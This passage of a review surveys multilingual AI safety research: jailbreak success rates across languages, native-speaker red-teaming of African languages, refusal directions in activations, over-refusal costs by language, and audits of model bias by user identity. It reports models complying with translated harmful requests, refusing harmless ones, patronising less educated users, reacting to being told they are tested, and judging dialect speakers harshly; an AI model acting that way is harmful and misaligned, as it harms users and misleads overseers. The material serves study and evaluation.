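| α | request | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |

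As an invented example, suppose a model has θ = 1 and a request has β = −1.5 and α = 1. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero, so the model responds safely with probability σ(2.5), or about 92%. If δ is −0.3 and γ is 0.2 in Swahili, the probability drops only to σ(2), or 88%. But if something about this request also goes wrong in Swahili, so that τ is 1.5, the probability falls to σ(0.5), or 62%.

The data alone can't determine all these numbers, because adding 1 to a language's γ and subtracting 1 from each of its τ values would leave every prediction unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked the 40 requests that behaved most similarly across languages and assumed their τ values were close to zero. They also used a statistical prior that pulls most of the other τ values towards zero unless there is strong evidence against this. This is reasonable, but it means "language difficulty"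 depends partly on which requests they picked as the reference.

Including the request-specific gap, τ, made the predictions more accurate. Given one safe and one unsafe response at random, the full equation assigned the safe one a higher probability of safety about 94% of the time, compared with 89% without τ. A prediction based only on the language was right 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%, partly because different models fail in different languages and the effects cancel when the models are pooled.

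The lowest-resource languages still did worst on this measure. After adjusting for each language's general difficulty, 44% of the non-reference requests were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. The share was between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. Responses in low-resource languages also varied more between repeated attempts, so asking each question only once is particularly unreliable in those languages.

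### When English is the weakest language

In 22 of the 61 configurations, the failure rate was highest in English. The effect was largest for xAI's Grok, which failed on 22.0% of English requests and 12.3% of Bengali ones. For its versions without extended reasoning, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. OpenAI's models more often followed the traditional pattern of failing more in languages other than English, with their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese.

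The 22 configurations that showed the reversal probably represent only six or seven models, because the 61 configurations come from just 16 models run with different amounts of randomness. The 22 include all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Anthropic.

But an earlier study, *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025), found a similar reversal. English was the safest language for the open models but one of the least safe for Claude Sonnet. *How I Aligned Your Model* concludes more generally that a model's results in English don't predict how safe it is in other languages.

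Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to a real lack of robustness in the affected models, since the Grok configurations without reasoning had the lowest θ. The equation can't support this explanation because its parameters only describe the reversal. θ is anchored to English, so a model that fails often in English will tend to get a low θ and a positive δ in other languages.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok failed less often in low-resource languages because it understood them too poorly to produce harmful answers. Only 2.2% of responses showed incomprehension, and correcting for it changed the failure rates by less than one percentage point. The English failure rate stayed 6 to 9 points above that of every low-resource language. They also read 300 pairs of answers from the affected configurations, in which the English answers complied in detail while the answers in low-resource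 languages were short refusals.

Another explanation is that the requests may work best in English because people wrote them in English. Zhang and colleagues think this is unlikely, because 22 of 53 configurations also did worst in English on the collection from *All Languages Matter*. The total was 22 on the earlier requests too, but eight Grok configurations did worst in English only on those, and eight OpenAI configurations did so only on the *All Languages Matter* collection. Whether a model shows the reversal therefore depends partly on the requests.

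Zhang and colleagues also suggest that developers aim for different balances between helpfulness and safety. If a developer trains a model to be more willing to answer, and does so mostly in English, that willingness might transfer to Bengali as poorly as refusals do. The reversal would then fit the theory of mismatched generalisation, which implies that training has weaker effects outside English, whether it encourages answering or refusing. Testing this would require the companies' training data.

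### What mistranslation contributes

Bad translations can distort these comparisons in both directions. If a translator turns a harmful request into a harmless one, a model that answers it may appear to have failed. If the translation is gibberish, the model can't comply and appears safe.

Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers to rate 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They found problems in 11%, even though Deng and colleagues had used human translators and had other native speakers check a sample. One translation had changed "hot-wire a car" to "warm a car".

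Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. It mattered more in the extreme cases, since six of the 50 largest gaps involved severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance. Correcting the translations would therefore remove some of the most extreme results but would not close the gap between languages.

Even an accurate translation can change how threatening a request seems. Native speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of 30 well-translated requests that had shown extreme gaps between languages. Some requests mentioned American institutions or slurs that mean little elsewhere. Others seemed less specific or less menacing in the target language. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but it suggests that a test built by translating American requests partly measures how well those requests fit other languages and cultures.

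The English originals are also flawed, because about 14% of the requests were harmless or mostly harmless. One asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card, and a model that refused to answer it would be counted as safe.

### Native speakers as testers

Marx and Dunaiski also tested longer conversations. They first replayed machine translations of conversations that had drawn harmful responses from models in English. Then they had native speakers correct the opening message and carry on the conversation, adapting to the models' replies. The average rate of harmful responses rose from 59.8% to 75.8%.

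| Language | Machine translation | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% |

Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor. That is doubtful, because English needed no translation, yet its rate rose by 15 points, more than the rates for isiZulu and isiXhosa. Much of the improvement probably came from having a person who could respond to what the model wrote.

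The two columns also seem to cover different models. The machine-translation percentages match averages over 55 conversations with each of the seven models, whereas the native speakers tested only three. They didn't test Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the lowest rates in the automated test, and its absence would raise the second column even if using native speakers made no difference.

Results also varied by tester. In isiZulu, one person got harmful responses in 29% of conversations and another in 79%, a wider gap than between any two languages in the table. Kiswahili had only one tester, so its one-point rise could easily reflect that person's technique.

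English and Afrikaans had the highest rates even when native speakers were typing. This is the opposite of the 2023 finding, but it doesn't show that isiXhosa speakers are better protected. The researchers started from conversations that had already succeeded in English, which favours a higher rate in English, and the models produced more irrelevant or nonsensical text in isiXhosa and isiZulu.

### Literal and local requests

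Someone in Accra who wants to do harm is unlikely to phrase the request like a translated American test question. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) therefore compared two versions of harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. One was a corrected literal translation, and the other was a rewrite by native speakers to suit local culture and ways of speaking.

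They looked at the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while reading a request. In English, subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives a direction, r, that earlier research has linked to refusal. Oppong and colleagues calculated the same difference in each African language, r′, and measured how much of the English signal it retained:

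retained share = (r · r′) / (r · r)

A share of 100% would mean that harmful and harmless requests in another language differ as much along the English direction as they do in English, and 0% would mean that they don't differ along it at all. The share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language reported in detail, and slightly negative in several. The exception was Llama in Swahili, at about 27%.

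Local phrasing made surprisingly little difference. The literal and local versions produced very similar internal signals and similar average probabilities of a standard refusal (1.05% and 1.15%). The main gap was between English and the African languages.

However, the internal signal doesn't predict refusals very well. The models refused more often in Hausa (3.6%) than in Swahili (0.2%), even though Hausa retained almost none of the English signal. The refusal rates also count only standard phrases, so they exclude refusals in unusual words or in the wrong language.

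The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and their developers hadn't specifically trained them for safety in African languages. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may behave differently. Their results are good evidence that English safety training transfers poorly in small open models, but weak evidence about how well it transfers in ChatGPT or Claude.

Other studies have found conflicting effects from local phrasing. *TukaBench* (2026), a set of tests for African languages, found that requests mentioning African people, institutions and situations exposed more failures than translated English ones. *How I Aligned Your Model* found that localising the requests made one small model, Apertus-8B, less safe in every language shown in the paper, but made the other leading open models safer in most of them. This may be partly because local requests can differ from translated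 ones in how harmful or recognisable they are, as well as in their cultural setting.

### Safe, or unable to answer

A model that can't write Yoruba can't explain how to make a weapon in Yoruba. Many tests sort answers only into safe and unsafe, so this kind of incompetence improves the model's safety score. Here is an invented example with 100 harmful requests in each language:

| | English | Yoruba |
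|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 80 | 40 |
| Gives a harmful answer | 20 | 20 |
| Writes something irrelevant or garbled | 0 | 40 |

The attack success rate is 20% in both English and Yoruba. But among the answers that make sense, a third are harmful in Yoruba, compared with a fifth in English. If the next version of the model writes better Yoruba and its refusals don't improve, the attack success rate in Yoruba could rise to 33%.

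*TukaBench* found that switching to African languages mainly increased deflection, meaning answers that don't engage with the request. Outright refusals became less common, while attack success rose for some models and stayed level or fell for others. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin and attributed much of their apparent safety to a failure to engage. In Yoruba, this was mainly because the models had trouble understanding the prompts.

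Safeguards can fail even when a model understands the request. Oppong and colleagues give an example in which Mistral understood a harmful request in Swahili and complied in fluent Swahili. Zhang and colleagues found a 2.2% incomprehension rate for Grok, which suggests that garbled answers are a smaller problem in large commercial models, at least in the languages they tested.

In *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, Cohere Labs, the research arm of an AI company, points out that as models improve, their confused answers will become either refusals or compliance, and nobody can currently predict which. A safety score from a model that barely works in a language is therefore a poor guide to how safe its successor will be in that language.

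The judges' harm labels also depend on the language of the answer. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) compared the labels given to 163 answers to Igbo requests before and after the answers were machine-translated. The labels matched only 72.4% of the time, and the share labeled harmful rose from 46.6% to 57.1% after translation. Translation alone therefore changed the result by about ten points, which is as large as many of the gaps between languages researchers are trying to measure.

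LLM judges seem to do better in languages with more available text. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) compared an LLM judge with human annotators in four Indian languages, and the attack success rates they measured differed by 5 percentage points in Hindi and by up to 9 in the others. Even with gaps of that size, the results show that Sarvam-M, an Indian model, is vulnerable to persuasion, since its average attack success rate was 70%. But its rates ranged only from 67% in Punjabi to 75% in Bengali, so the judge isn't accurate enough to rank the languages.

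Deployed systems also depend on safety filters, which face the same difficulty. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* notes that one filter is now reported to cover 17 languages and another 119, but that their multilingual training data relies heavily on machine-translated English examples. A filter can therefore nominally cover a language but miss harms that its speakers express differently from English speakers.

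### Which languages researchers test

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025) reviewed nearly 300 safety papers published over five years in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional society. The vast majority concerned English, and the imbalance grew over time. Mandarin Chinese came second, with about a tenth as much research. Researchers mostly covered other languages in large multilingual comparisons and rarely studied one in depth.

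The review also describes a gap between what deployed models can do in other languages and how well safety training covers those languages. It calls on companies and academics to do more about it.

A shortage of data makes the gap harder to close. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that languages with less text online generally get worse machine translations. Because developers often begin by translating English safety data for training and testing, translated tests are least likely to reveal weak safeguards in the languages most likely to have them.

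Governments have begun joint testing of safeguards across languages. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, describes one exercise in its *Issue Brief on Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations* (2026). Singapore's AI Safety Institute led it, with partners including Japan, Kenya, France and the UK. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages to test for five categories of harm. If that means about 600 prompts per language, the test could reliably distinguish a failure rate of 5% from one of 10%, but not 5% from 6%.

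## What safety training costs users of each language

Tests built from harmful requests don't measure whether a model refuses more harmless questions in some languages than in others, or answers them in less detail. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured how much safety training reduces models' usefulness in six languages. Their data from two of the four models support their conclusion that people who don't write in English consistently lose more. A third model showed almost no difference, and in the fourth, English users lost the most.

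### Separating safety training from language ability

Comparing one model's helpfulness in two languages can't show how much safety training reduced it in each. Suppose a safety-trained model scores 80 for helpfulness in English and 60 in Korean. If it would have scored 82 and 75 without the training, the training lowered its English score by 2 points and its Korean score by 15. If it would have scored 90 and 62, the training lowered its English score by 10 points and its Korean score by only 2, and the remaining gap comes from the model's weaker Korean.

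Yoon and colleagues therefore compared each model with a copy of itself modified to remove most refusals. If the model writes poor Korean, so does the copy, and the weakness largely cancels out. A model straight from pre-training would be a worse comparison because it doesn't reliably follow instructions, and developers don't publish versions trained only to be helpful. The copy only approximates such a version, because it keeps the rest of its post-training and removing the refusals may have side effects.

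Yoon and colleagues used test requests that sound risky but are harmless, because everyday questions rarely trigger a model's caution and it makes little sense to grade how helpful an answer to a truly harmful request is. They drew 100 prompts each from XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, whose prompts come closest to being harmful. GPT-4o translated the 300 prompts into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, for a total of 1,800 test instances including the English originals.

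Four open-weight models and their copies answered every prompt. GPT-5-mini judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and chose the more helpful one or called a tie. The main measures are:

Safety Cost = how often the judge prefers the copy to the safety-trained model

Marginal Safety Cost = Safety Cost in a language − Safety Cost in English

Safety Gain = the copy's rate of unsafe answers − the safety-trained model's rate

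A tie counts as half a win for each side. For Safety Gain, the researchers used the 315 harmful requests that Deng and colleagues had collected in 2023. These are the results for Google's Gemma 3 in English and Korean:

| | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Cost on XSTest | 21.0% | 38.2% |
| Safety Cost on OR-Bench | 7.5% | 33.0% |
| Safety Cost on OR-Bench-Hard | 24.0% | 41.5% |
| Average Safety Cost | 17.5% | 37.6% |
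| Unsafe answers from the copy | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Unsafe answers from the safety-trained model | 5.4% | 5.7% |
| Safety Gain | 78.4 points | 76.5 points |

Korean's Marginal Safety Cost is about 20 points (37.6 − 17.5). Korean speakers get almost the same protection as English speakers at more than twice the cost.

The name "Safety Cost" is slightly misleading, because a score of 50% would mean the two versions were equally helpful. At 37.6%, the judge still preferred the safety-trained Gemma more often than the copy, even in Korean. The safety-trained version's advantage was smaller in Korean than in English, but this doesn't show that safety training made Gemma less helpful to Korean speakers overall.

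### Which models cost other languages more

| Model | Safety Cost in English | Average in the other five languages | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 18% | 37% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 28% | 39% | +10.9 |
| Llama 3.3 | 50% | 51% | +0.6 |
| Qwen3 | 57% | 47% | −10.3 |

The models differ far more in English than in the other languages. Gemma has the largest gap, mainly because its safety-trained version does so well in English against the copy.

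Llama's result is hard to interpret because its copy still refused many requests. The copy gave unsafe answers to only 30% of the harmful English requests, compared with 66% to 84% for the other copies. On XSTest in English, it refused eight harmless prompts, one more than the safety-trained model. The two versions differ so little that one would expect a Safety Cost near 50% in every language, which makes Llama weak evidence for or against a language gap.

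Yoon and colleagues say that most of the non-English languages suffer a *double penalty*, meaning weaker protection than in English and a greater loss of usefulness. Their tables show this in nine of the 20 combinations of model and language, but in no combination are both penalties large. Gemma accounts for four of the nine. In those languages, its loss of usefulness is 16 to 20 points greater than in English, but its protection is only 1 to 2 points weaker, or three to seven answers out of 315. Llama has the opposite pattern, with protection 4 to 6 points weaker in three languages but an extra loss of usefulness below 5 points.

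Safety Gain can also make protection look weaker than it is. The safety-trained Gemma gave just one more unsafe answer in Korean than in English, while the copy gave five fewer. Most of the difference in Safety Gain therefore comes from the copy, because safety training had fewer unsafe answers to prevent in Korean.

The penalty from safety training seems to be 2 to 14 points smaller for Qwen3's non-English users than for its English users. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to safeguards that don't engage outside English, which would mean that non-English users are less protected. The Korean results fit this explanation, since Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 10.2% of harmful requests in Korean, compared with 6.7% in English. But in Arabic the unsafe rate was only 7.0%, even though the reduction in the penalty was almost as large as in Korean (13.3 points). Qwen3's safeguards clearly worked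 on harmful requests in Arabic, so the model may have handled harmless requests better in Arabic than in English.

Even languages with plenty of training text can be treated unequally. Chinese got about the same Safety Gain as English in Gemma and Qwen2.5, but its Safety Cost was 16.1 points higher in Gemma and 5.6 points higher in Qwen2.5. In Llama and Qwen3, Chinese had a lower Safety Cost than English.

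### Thinner answers

Refusals explain only part of the gap between Korean and English. On OR-Bench, the safety-trained Gemma refused one English prompt and six Korean ones out of 100, while its copy refused none in either language. Even if each of the five extra refusals turned a certain win into a certain loss, they would account for only 5 points of the 25.5-point gap in Safety Cost. On XSTest, Gemma refused fewer prompts in Korean than in English, yet its Safety Cost was 17 points higher in Korean.

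Refusals matter more for prompts nearest the border between safe and harmful. On OR-Bench-Hard, Gemma refused 22 prompts in English and 33 in Korean, which could explain up to 11 points of the 17.5-point gap between the two languages.

The rest of the gap comes from pairs in which both versions answered but the judge found one answer better. In one English example, a request for steps to test security cameras, the safety-trained Qwen2.5 gave a sound list of ten. The copy gave 14, including checks of the alarm connection and the camera's ability to pan and zoom, and the judge rated it slightly better. Unlike someone who gets a refusal, a user who gets the shorter list has no way to tell that anything is missing, so they don't know to look elsewhere.

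Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the judge's reasons for preferring one answer over the other. The most common reasons in every language were practical detail and breadth of coverage, which they take as evidence that safety training suppresses detail. But the labels cover wins by both versions, and the judge had instructions to reward informative answers. The labels therefore show the judge's criteria, but not necessarily what safety training removed.

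### How well the language gap holds up

Removing refusals might have damaged the copies more in some languages than in others. To check, the researchers gave the original models and the copies general-ability tests. Scores changed about as much in English as in other languages, typically within two points. The scores of Gemma's copy fell slightly more outside English, which would make it lose more comparisons there and make the language gap look smaller.

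Answer length is a more serious problem. The typical English answer from Gemma's copy was 0.71 times as long as the safety-trained model's, while in the other languages the two were about equal. A judge biased towards longer answers would therefore favour the safety-trained version mostly in English. When Yoon and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length, most of the average gap remained, though it fell from 19.3 to 13.3 points for Gemma and from 10.9 to 8.0 for Qwen2.5.

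Another test used 300 everyday instructions that shouldn't trigger any caution. Qwen2.5's gap disappeared, which is good evidence that the gap depends on risky-sounding requests. Gemma's fell to 6.2 points, so perhaps a third of its gap has a more general cause.

The most direct check was to repeat safety training from scratch. The researchers trained two versions of a small Qwen3 base model on 80,000 examples each. Both training sets included the same 60,000 multilingual examples. The other 20,000 were English safety examples for one version and ordinary instructions for the other, which served as a comparison model with no safety training.

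The Safety Cost was 57.9% in English and between 39.5% and 43.8% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. This matches the reversed pattern in the released Qwen3 fairly well, which suggests the copies are a reasonable stand-in. The result doesn't reproduce the main finding, because the Safety Cost was again highest in English.

This makes the main finding harder to explain. If caution learned in English transfers poorly to other languages, as the theory of mismatched generalisation suggests, English speakers should also face most of the needless caution. Gemma and Qwen2.5 must have learned something different. Perhaps their developers taught them to refuse in many languages but taught them to handle borderline requests carefully mainly in English. Checking this would require access to the training data.

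Only one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese checked GPT-5-mini's judgments, on about 100 pairs per language. When both the speaker and the model picked a winner, they agreed 88% to 93% of the time, and agreement was only slightly lower in Korean and Chinese than in English. Nobody checked the model's judgments in Vietnamese, Arabic or Thai. GPT-5.2, a stronger judge, found similar gaps in the languages it assessed.

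Machine translation is unlikely to explain the gap. Native speakers rated the Korean and Chinese translations at nearly 4.8 out of 5 for faithfulness. Chinese had the lowest automatic translation quality scores of the five languages but the smallest gap in both Gemma and Qwen2.5.

The prompts may not all have been harmless. One is a question about how people made homemade explosives in past conflicts, and some readers would want a model to be careful with that. *How I Aligned Your Model* used a language model to check OR-Bench and found that about 20% of the prompts were harmful enough to deserve a refusal. For those prompts, a high Safety Cost may be good.

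In an independent study, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tested three of the same models, plus the Indian model Sarvam-M, in English and five Indian languages. They sometimes added a note saying that the conversation was a safety test. The note made the models more cautious, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 6.9% to 11.3% in the Indian languages but by only 1.1 percentage points in English. Weak language ability can't easily explain this, because each model's ability was the same with and without the note.

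Outside researchers can't apply Yoon and colleagues' method to closed models such as ChatGPT, because it requires modifying the model, but they can count refusals. *HealMed* (2026) posed medical questions to four closed models in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 1.5% of them in Swahili and 2% in Zulu, but none in English. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. These figures are reassuring, but *HealMed* counted only refusals that contained no useful information, so an answer that left out half the relevant advice would not have counted.

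### Adding safety data in other languages

An obvious remedy is to train models on safety examples in more languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) introduces RefusEU, a dataset that pairs each harmful request with a refusal and a harmful answer. It covers 12 European languages, and the researchers class six of them, from Polish to Latvian, as low-resource. They took copies of Llama 3.1 that no longer refused harmful requests and used DPO to train them to prefer the refusals.

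These are the shares of harmful requests that the 70-billion-parameter model answered harmfully:

| Safety data | Training pairs | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 0.2% | 0.8% |

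Training on English examples alone removed most harmful answers in every language, but 19.8% remained in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. Training in all 12 languages brought both figures below 1.5%.

The datasets differed in size as well as language, so the comparison mixes the effects of the two. But six times as much data in high-resource languages only cut the rate in low-resource languages from 9.1% to 5.2%, while then doubling the data by adding low-resource languages cut it to 0.8%. This suggests that the language of the examples matters in itself. A run with the same number of examples in each condition would separate the two effects.

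Results from the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model seem to contradict this. After training only in English, 2.5% of its answers were harmful, compared with 3.5% after training in all 12 languages. But the English-trained version replied in the user's language only 47% of the time for low-resource languages, and 23% of the time for Slovak. A refusal in the wrong language still counts as safe, even though it is of little use to someone who can't read it.

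Krasnodębska and colleagues didn't measure needless refusals, and their training data contained no harmless requests to discourage such refusals. They had a judge rate, from 1 to 5, how correctly the models carried out short everyday tasks. With training in all 12 languages, the large model's score fell from 4.5 to 4.3 in the high-resource languages and from 4.2 to 3.3 in the low-resource ones. The training that best protected speakers of low-resource languages also reduced the model's usefulness to them the most. Scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test barely changed, which is a reason not to rely on such tests to detect this kind of loss.

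Including harmless requests in the training data should help. *How I Aligned Your Model* did this in 44 languages, pairing harmful requests with similarly worded harmless ones. After supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, three small models changed as follows:

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 51.4 |
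| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 68.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 76.2 |

Apertus became less likely both to comply with harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones, so safety training doesn't have to increase needless refusals. Olmo refused far more of the requests labelled harmless, although some of the added refusals may be justified, since human raters agreed with only 65% of those labels. All three models got worse at maths, perhaps because of the general instruction data in the training mix. Protection improved almost as much in languages missing from the training data, which is encouraging for languages without such data.

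### A perfect refusal rate in Hausa

These measurements assume that the model can write the language. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) studied a model that mostly can't. They trained a small Qwen2.5 model on harmful requests in Hausa, a West African language with more than 200 million speakers by their count. The 10,000 training examples were machine-translated, and people had corrected 3,000 of them.

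Every version of the model, including the original before any Hausa safety training, scored 100% for refusing harmful requests, so the score could not show any improvement from the training. The score also included answers that weren't refusals. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, the original model gave a muddled description of the shop, which the judge counted as safe. The judge rated 96% of the original model's "refusals" as low quality.

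| Version | Harmless requests refused | Language quality of refusals (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% | 0.02 |
| Fine-tuned on corrected examples | 40.5% | 0.24 |
| Fine-tuned on all examples | 24.5% | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned on all examples, then DPO | 11.0% | 0.04 |

Fine-tuning taught the model to refuse in readable Hausa, but it also refused many harmless questions. More data improved both results, even though all the added examples were uncorrected machine translations. DPO then removed most of the needless refusals, but the model lost nearly all its fluency. Lemofouet and colleagues explain that DPO rewards a model for ranking one answer above another, so it doesn't require the better answer to be well written. The low refusal rate after DPO may therefore be no better a sign than the original model's low rate.

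The study's helpfulness scores should be treated with some caution because they seem inconsistent with its refusal rates. The paper gives full marks for a helpful answer, half marks for a partial one and none for a refusal. The original model refused 9.6% of harmless requests, so it should score at least 45% even if all its other answers were only partial, but the paper reports 25.6%. Perhaps the two figures count refusals differently.

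The judge also rewarded fluent but wrong answers. When asked what *dahu* is, the model fine-tuned on all the examples said it was an organisation that looks after animals, but according to the reference answer it is a food made from millet. The judge rated the reply helpful and its Hausa high quality, so even the best version's scores probably overstate its usefulness to Hausa speakers.

Safety Cost wouldn't solve this problem, because a judge can't say much about which of two garbled answers is more helpful. Yoon and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they repeated safety training from scratch, and had to leave out Korean because their small models wrote it too badly to compare.

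## Audits that change only who the user appears to be

Two people who write in the same language can still get different answers, because a chatbot may know a user's name, remember earlier conversations, or pick up clues from how someone writes. Researchers measure the effect of such details with paired audits, in which they ask a model the same question twice and change only one detail about the user. Any consistent difference between the answers then comes from that detail.

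The difference has to be consistent because chatbots often answer the same prompt differently on different tries. A model might advise John to become a doctor and Mary to become a nurse, then do the reverse a minute later. Auditors therefore need many pairs of prompts. They also have to make sure that each edit changes only what they intend, which is often harder.

### Biographies attached to exam questions

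Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, added short first-person biographies before 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 from science exams. The biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small Llama 3 8B answered each question with and without a biography.

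On TruthfulQA, all three models were less accurate for users with little schooling and for non-native speakers. Claude showed the largest effects. These are its scores in one experiment, where the biographies gave the same hobbies and interests:

| Biography | TruthfulQA | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 95.6% |
| American, highly educated | 76.5% | 94.1% |
| Iranian, highly educated | 77.4% | 94.8% |
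| American, less educated | 74.1% | 91.7% |
| Iranian, less educated | 66.2% | 69.3% |

The traits had a larger effect together than separately. Compared with giving no biography, scores on the science questions fell by 3.9 points for the less educated American, 0.8 for the educated Iranian, and 26.3 for the less educated Iranian.

Refusals count as wrong answers in these scores, and they follow the same pattern. Claude refused 3.6% of questions with no biography and 10.9% when the biography described a user who was both foreign and less educated. When the user had only one of those traits, it refused between 3.0% and 3.8%. GPT-4 almost never refused, and Llama refused less than 2% of questions for every group.

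Some of the refusals are hard to defend. When a user from a Russian village asked on which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude replied that this was unrelated to his interests, such as fishing and cars. It answered the same question correctly for other users.

The researchers also found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, compared with under 1% for highly educated ones. In several examples, Claude speaks in broken English about life in "my village". It may have been playing the character in the biography instead of talking down to the user. The answer is useless either way, but role-play would be less likely in an ordinary chat, where people rarely provide a biography.

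The results for the other models are less clear. In the experiment above, GPT-4 showed no significant differences. Llama scored higher on TruthfulQA for the less educated Iranian user (50.1%) than with no biography (44.1%), and lower on science questions for the highly educated American than for the less educated one.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues presented the study at a major AI conference in January 2026, but the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so its results are weak evidence about current chatbots. The biographies were also stylised. One user mentions his lack of "book learnin'", and the researchers acknowledge that such caricatures may exaggerate the effect.

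The more recent *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) varies the fluency of the user's English and uses no biographies. The researchers took real requests for help with writing, originally in Chinese, and had a language model translate them into English at different levels of fluency. They graded five aspects of fluency, such as vocabulary and spelling, from 1 to 4, and gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models. An extra point on one aspect typically went with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale, while a tenfold increase in model size went with a gain of about 0.21 points. The models didn't copy spelling mistakes, but they did reproduce weak organisation and vocabulary, which doesn't help someone who wants a polished letter.

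Part of this gap may be unavoidable, because one of the five aspects is content, and a request with fewer details is harder for anyone to fulfil. When Zhou and colleagues compared requests with closely matching meanings, better grammar was associated with slightly worse answers. The study is therefore good evidence that clearer requests get better answers, but weaker evidence that models penalise English for being non-native.

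### Dialect after preference training

A user's dialect can reveal their background even if they never state it. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models texts in African American English or standard American English and asked, without mentioning race, what sort of person would write them. In one version of the test, the paired texts had the same meaning.

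The models associated African American English with adjectives such as "lazy" and with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. Yet when the researchers asked about African Americans directly, the models described them much more positively.

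To see what preference training contributes, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, which did. They scored the adjectives each model preferred from −2 (very negative) to +2 (very positive):

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Shown African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Only the improvement in the first row is statistically significant. This is probably because the preference data discouraged open racism but contained no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects alike. This resembles the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues blamed for some jailbreaks. The comparison may not isolate the effect of human feedback, because GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 could differ in other ways.

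More recent work suggests that some of this prejudice persists. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models writing in the dialect still reproduce stereotypes about African Americans' upbringing, but in a more positive tone than human writers use.

### Stated race and refusals

Hofmann and colleagues asked models to judge a stranger, whereas Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, tested how users' own race and dialect affect the answers they get. They asked two small open-weight models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL, to complete sentence openings from Wikipedia about race, gender, religion and politics. In some prompts the user began by stating a race or nationality, as in "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". In others the user gave no such details but wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean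 English or standard English.

Qwen never refused, but Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was White. The prompts differed by one word, so no other difference in wording can explain the gap.

Haq and Saldías also report that dialect nearly eliminates refusals, and call this a "dialect jailbreak". Their own counts suggest a simpler explanation. Nearly all of Gemma's failures were "soft" refusals, such as asking for the full prompt:

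| User's prompt | Approximate share of soft refusals |
|---|---|
| States that he is Black | 29% |
| States that he is White or Singaporean | 19% |
| African American English, no biography | 5% |
| Standard English, no biography | 4% |
| Singaporean English, no biography | 1% |

Someone writing standard English with no biography was slightly less likely to get a soft refusal than someone writing African American English. So the introductory sentence seems to cause most of the difference, and dialect does little to get past safeguards. Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals cited a policy or plainly declined, and it is fairly reasonable for a model to ask for the rest of a half-finished sentence. It is still unfair if Black users more often have to ask twice, but safety training may not be the cause.

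### Names

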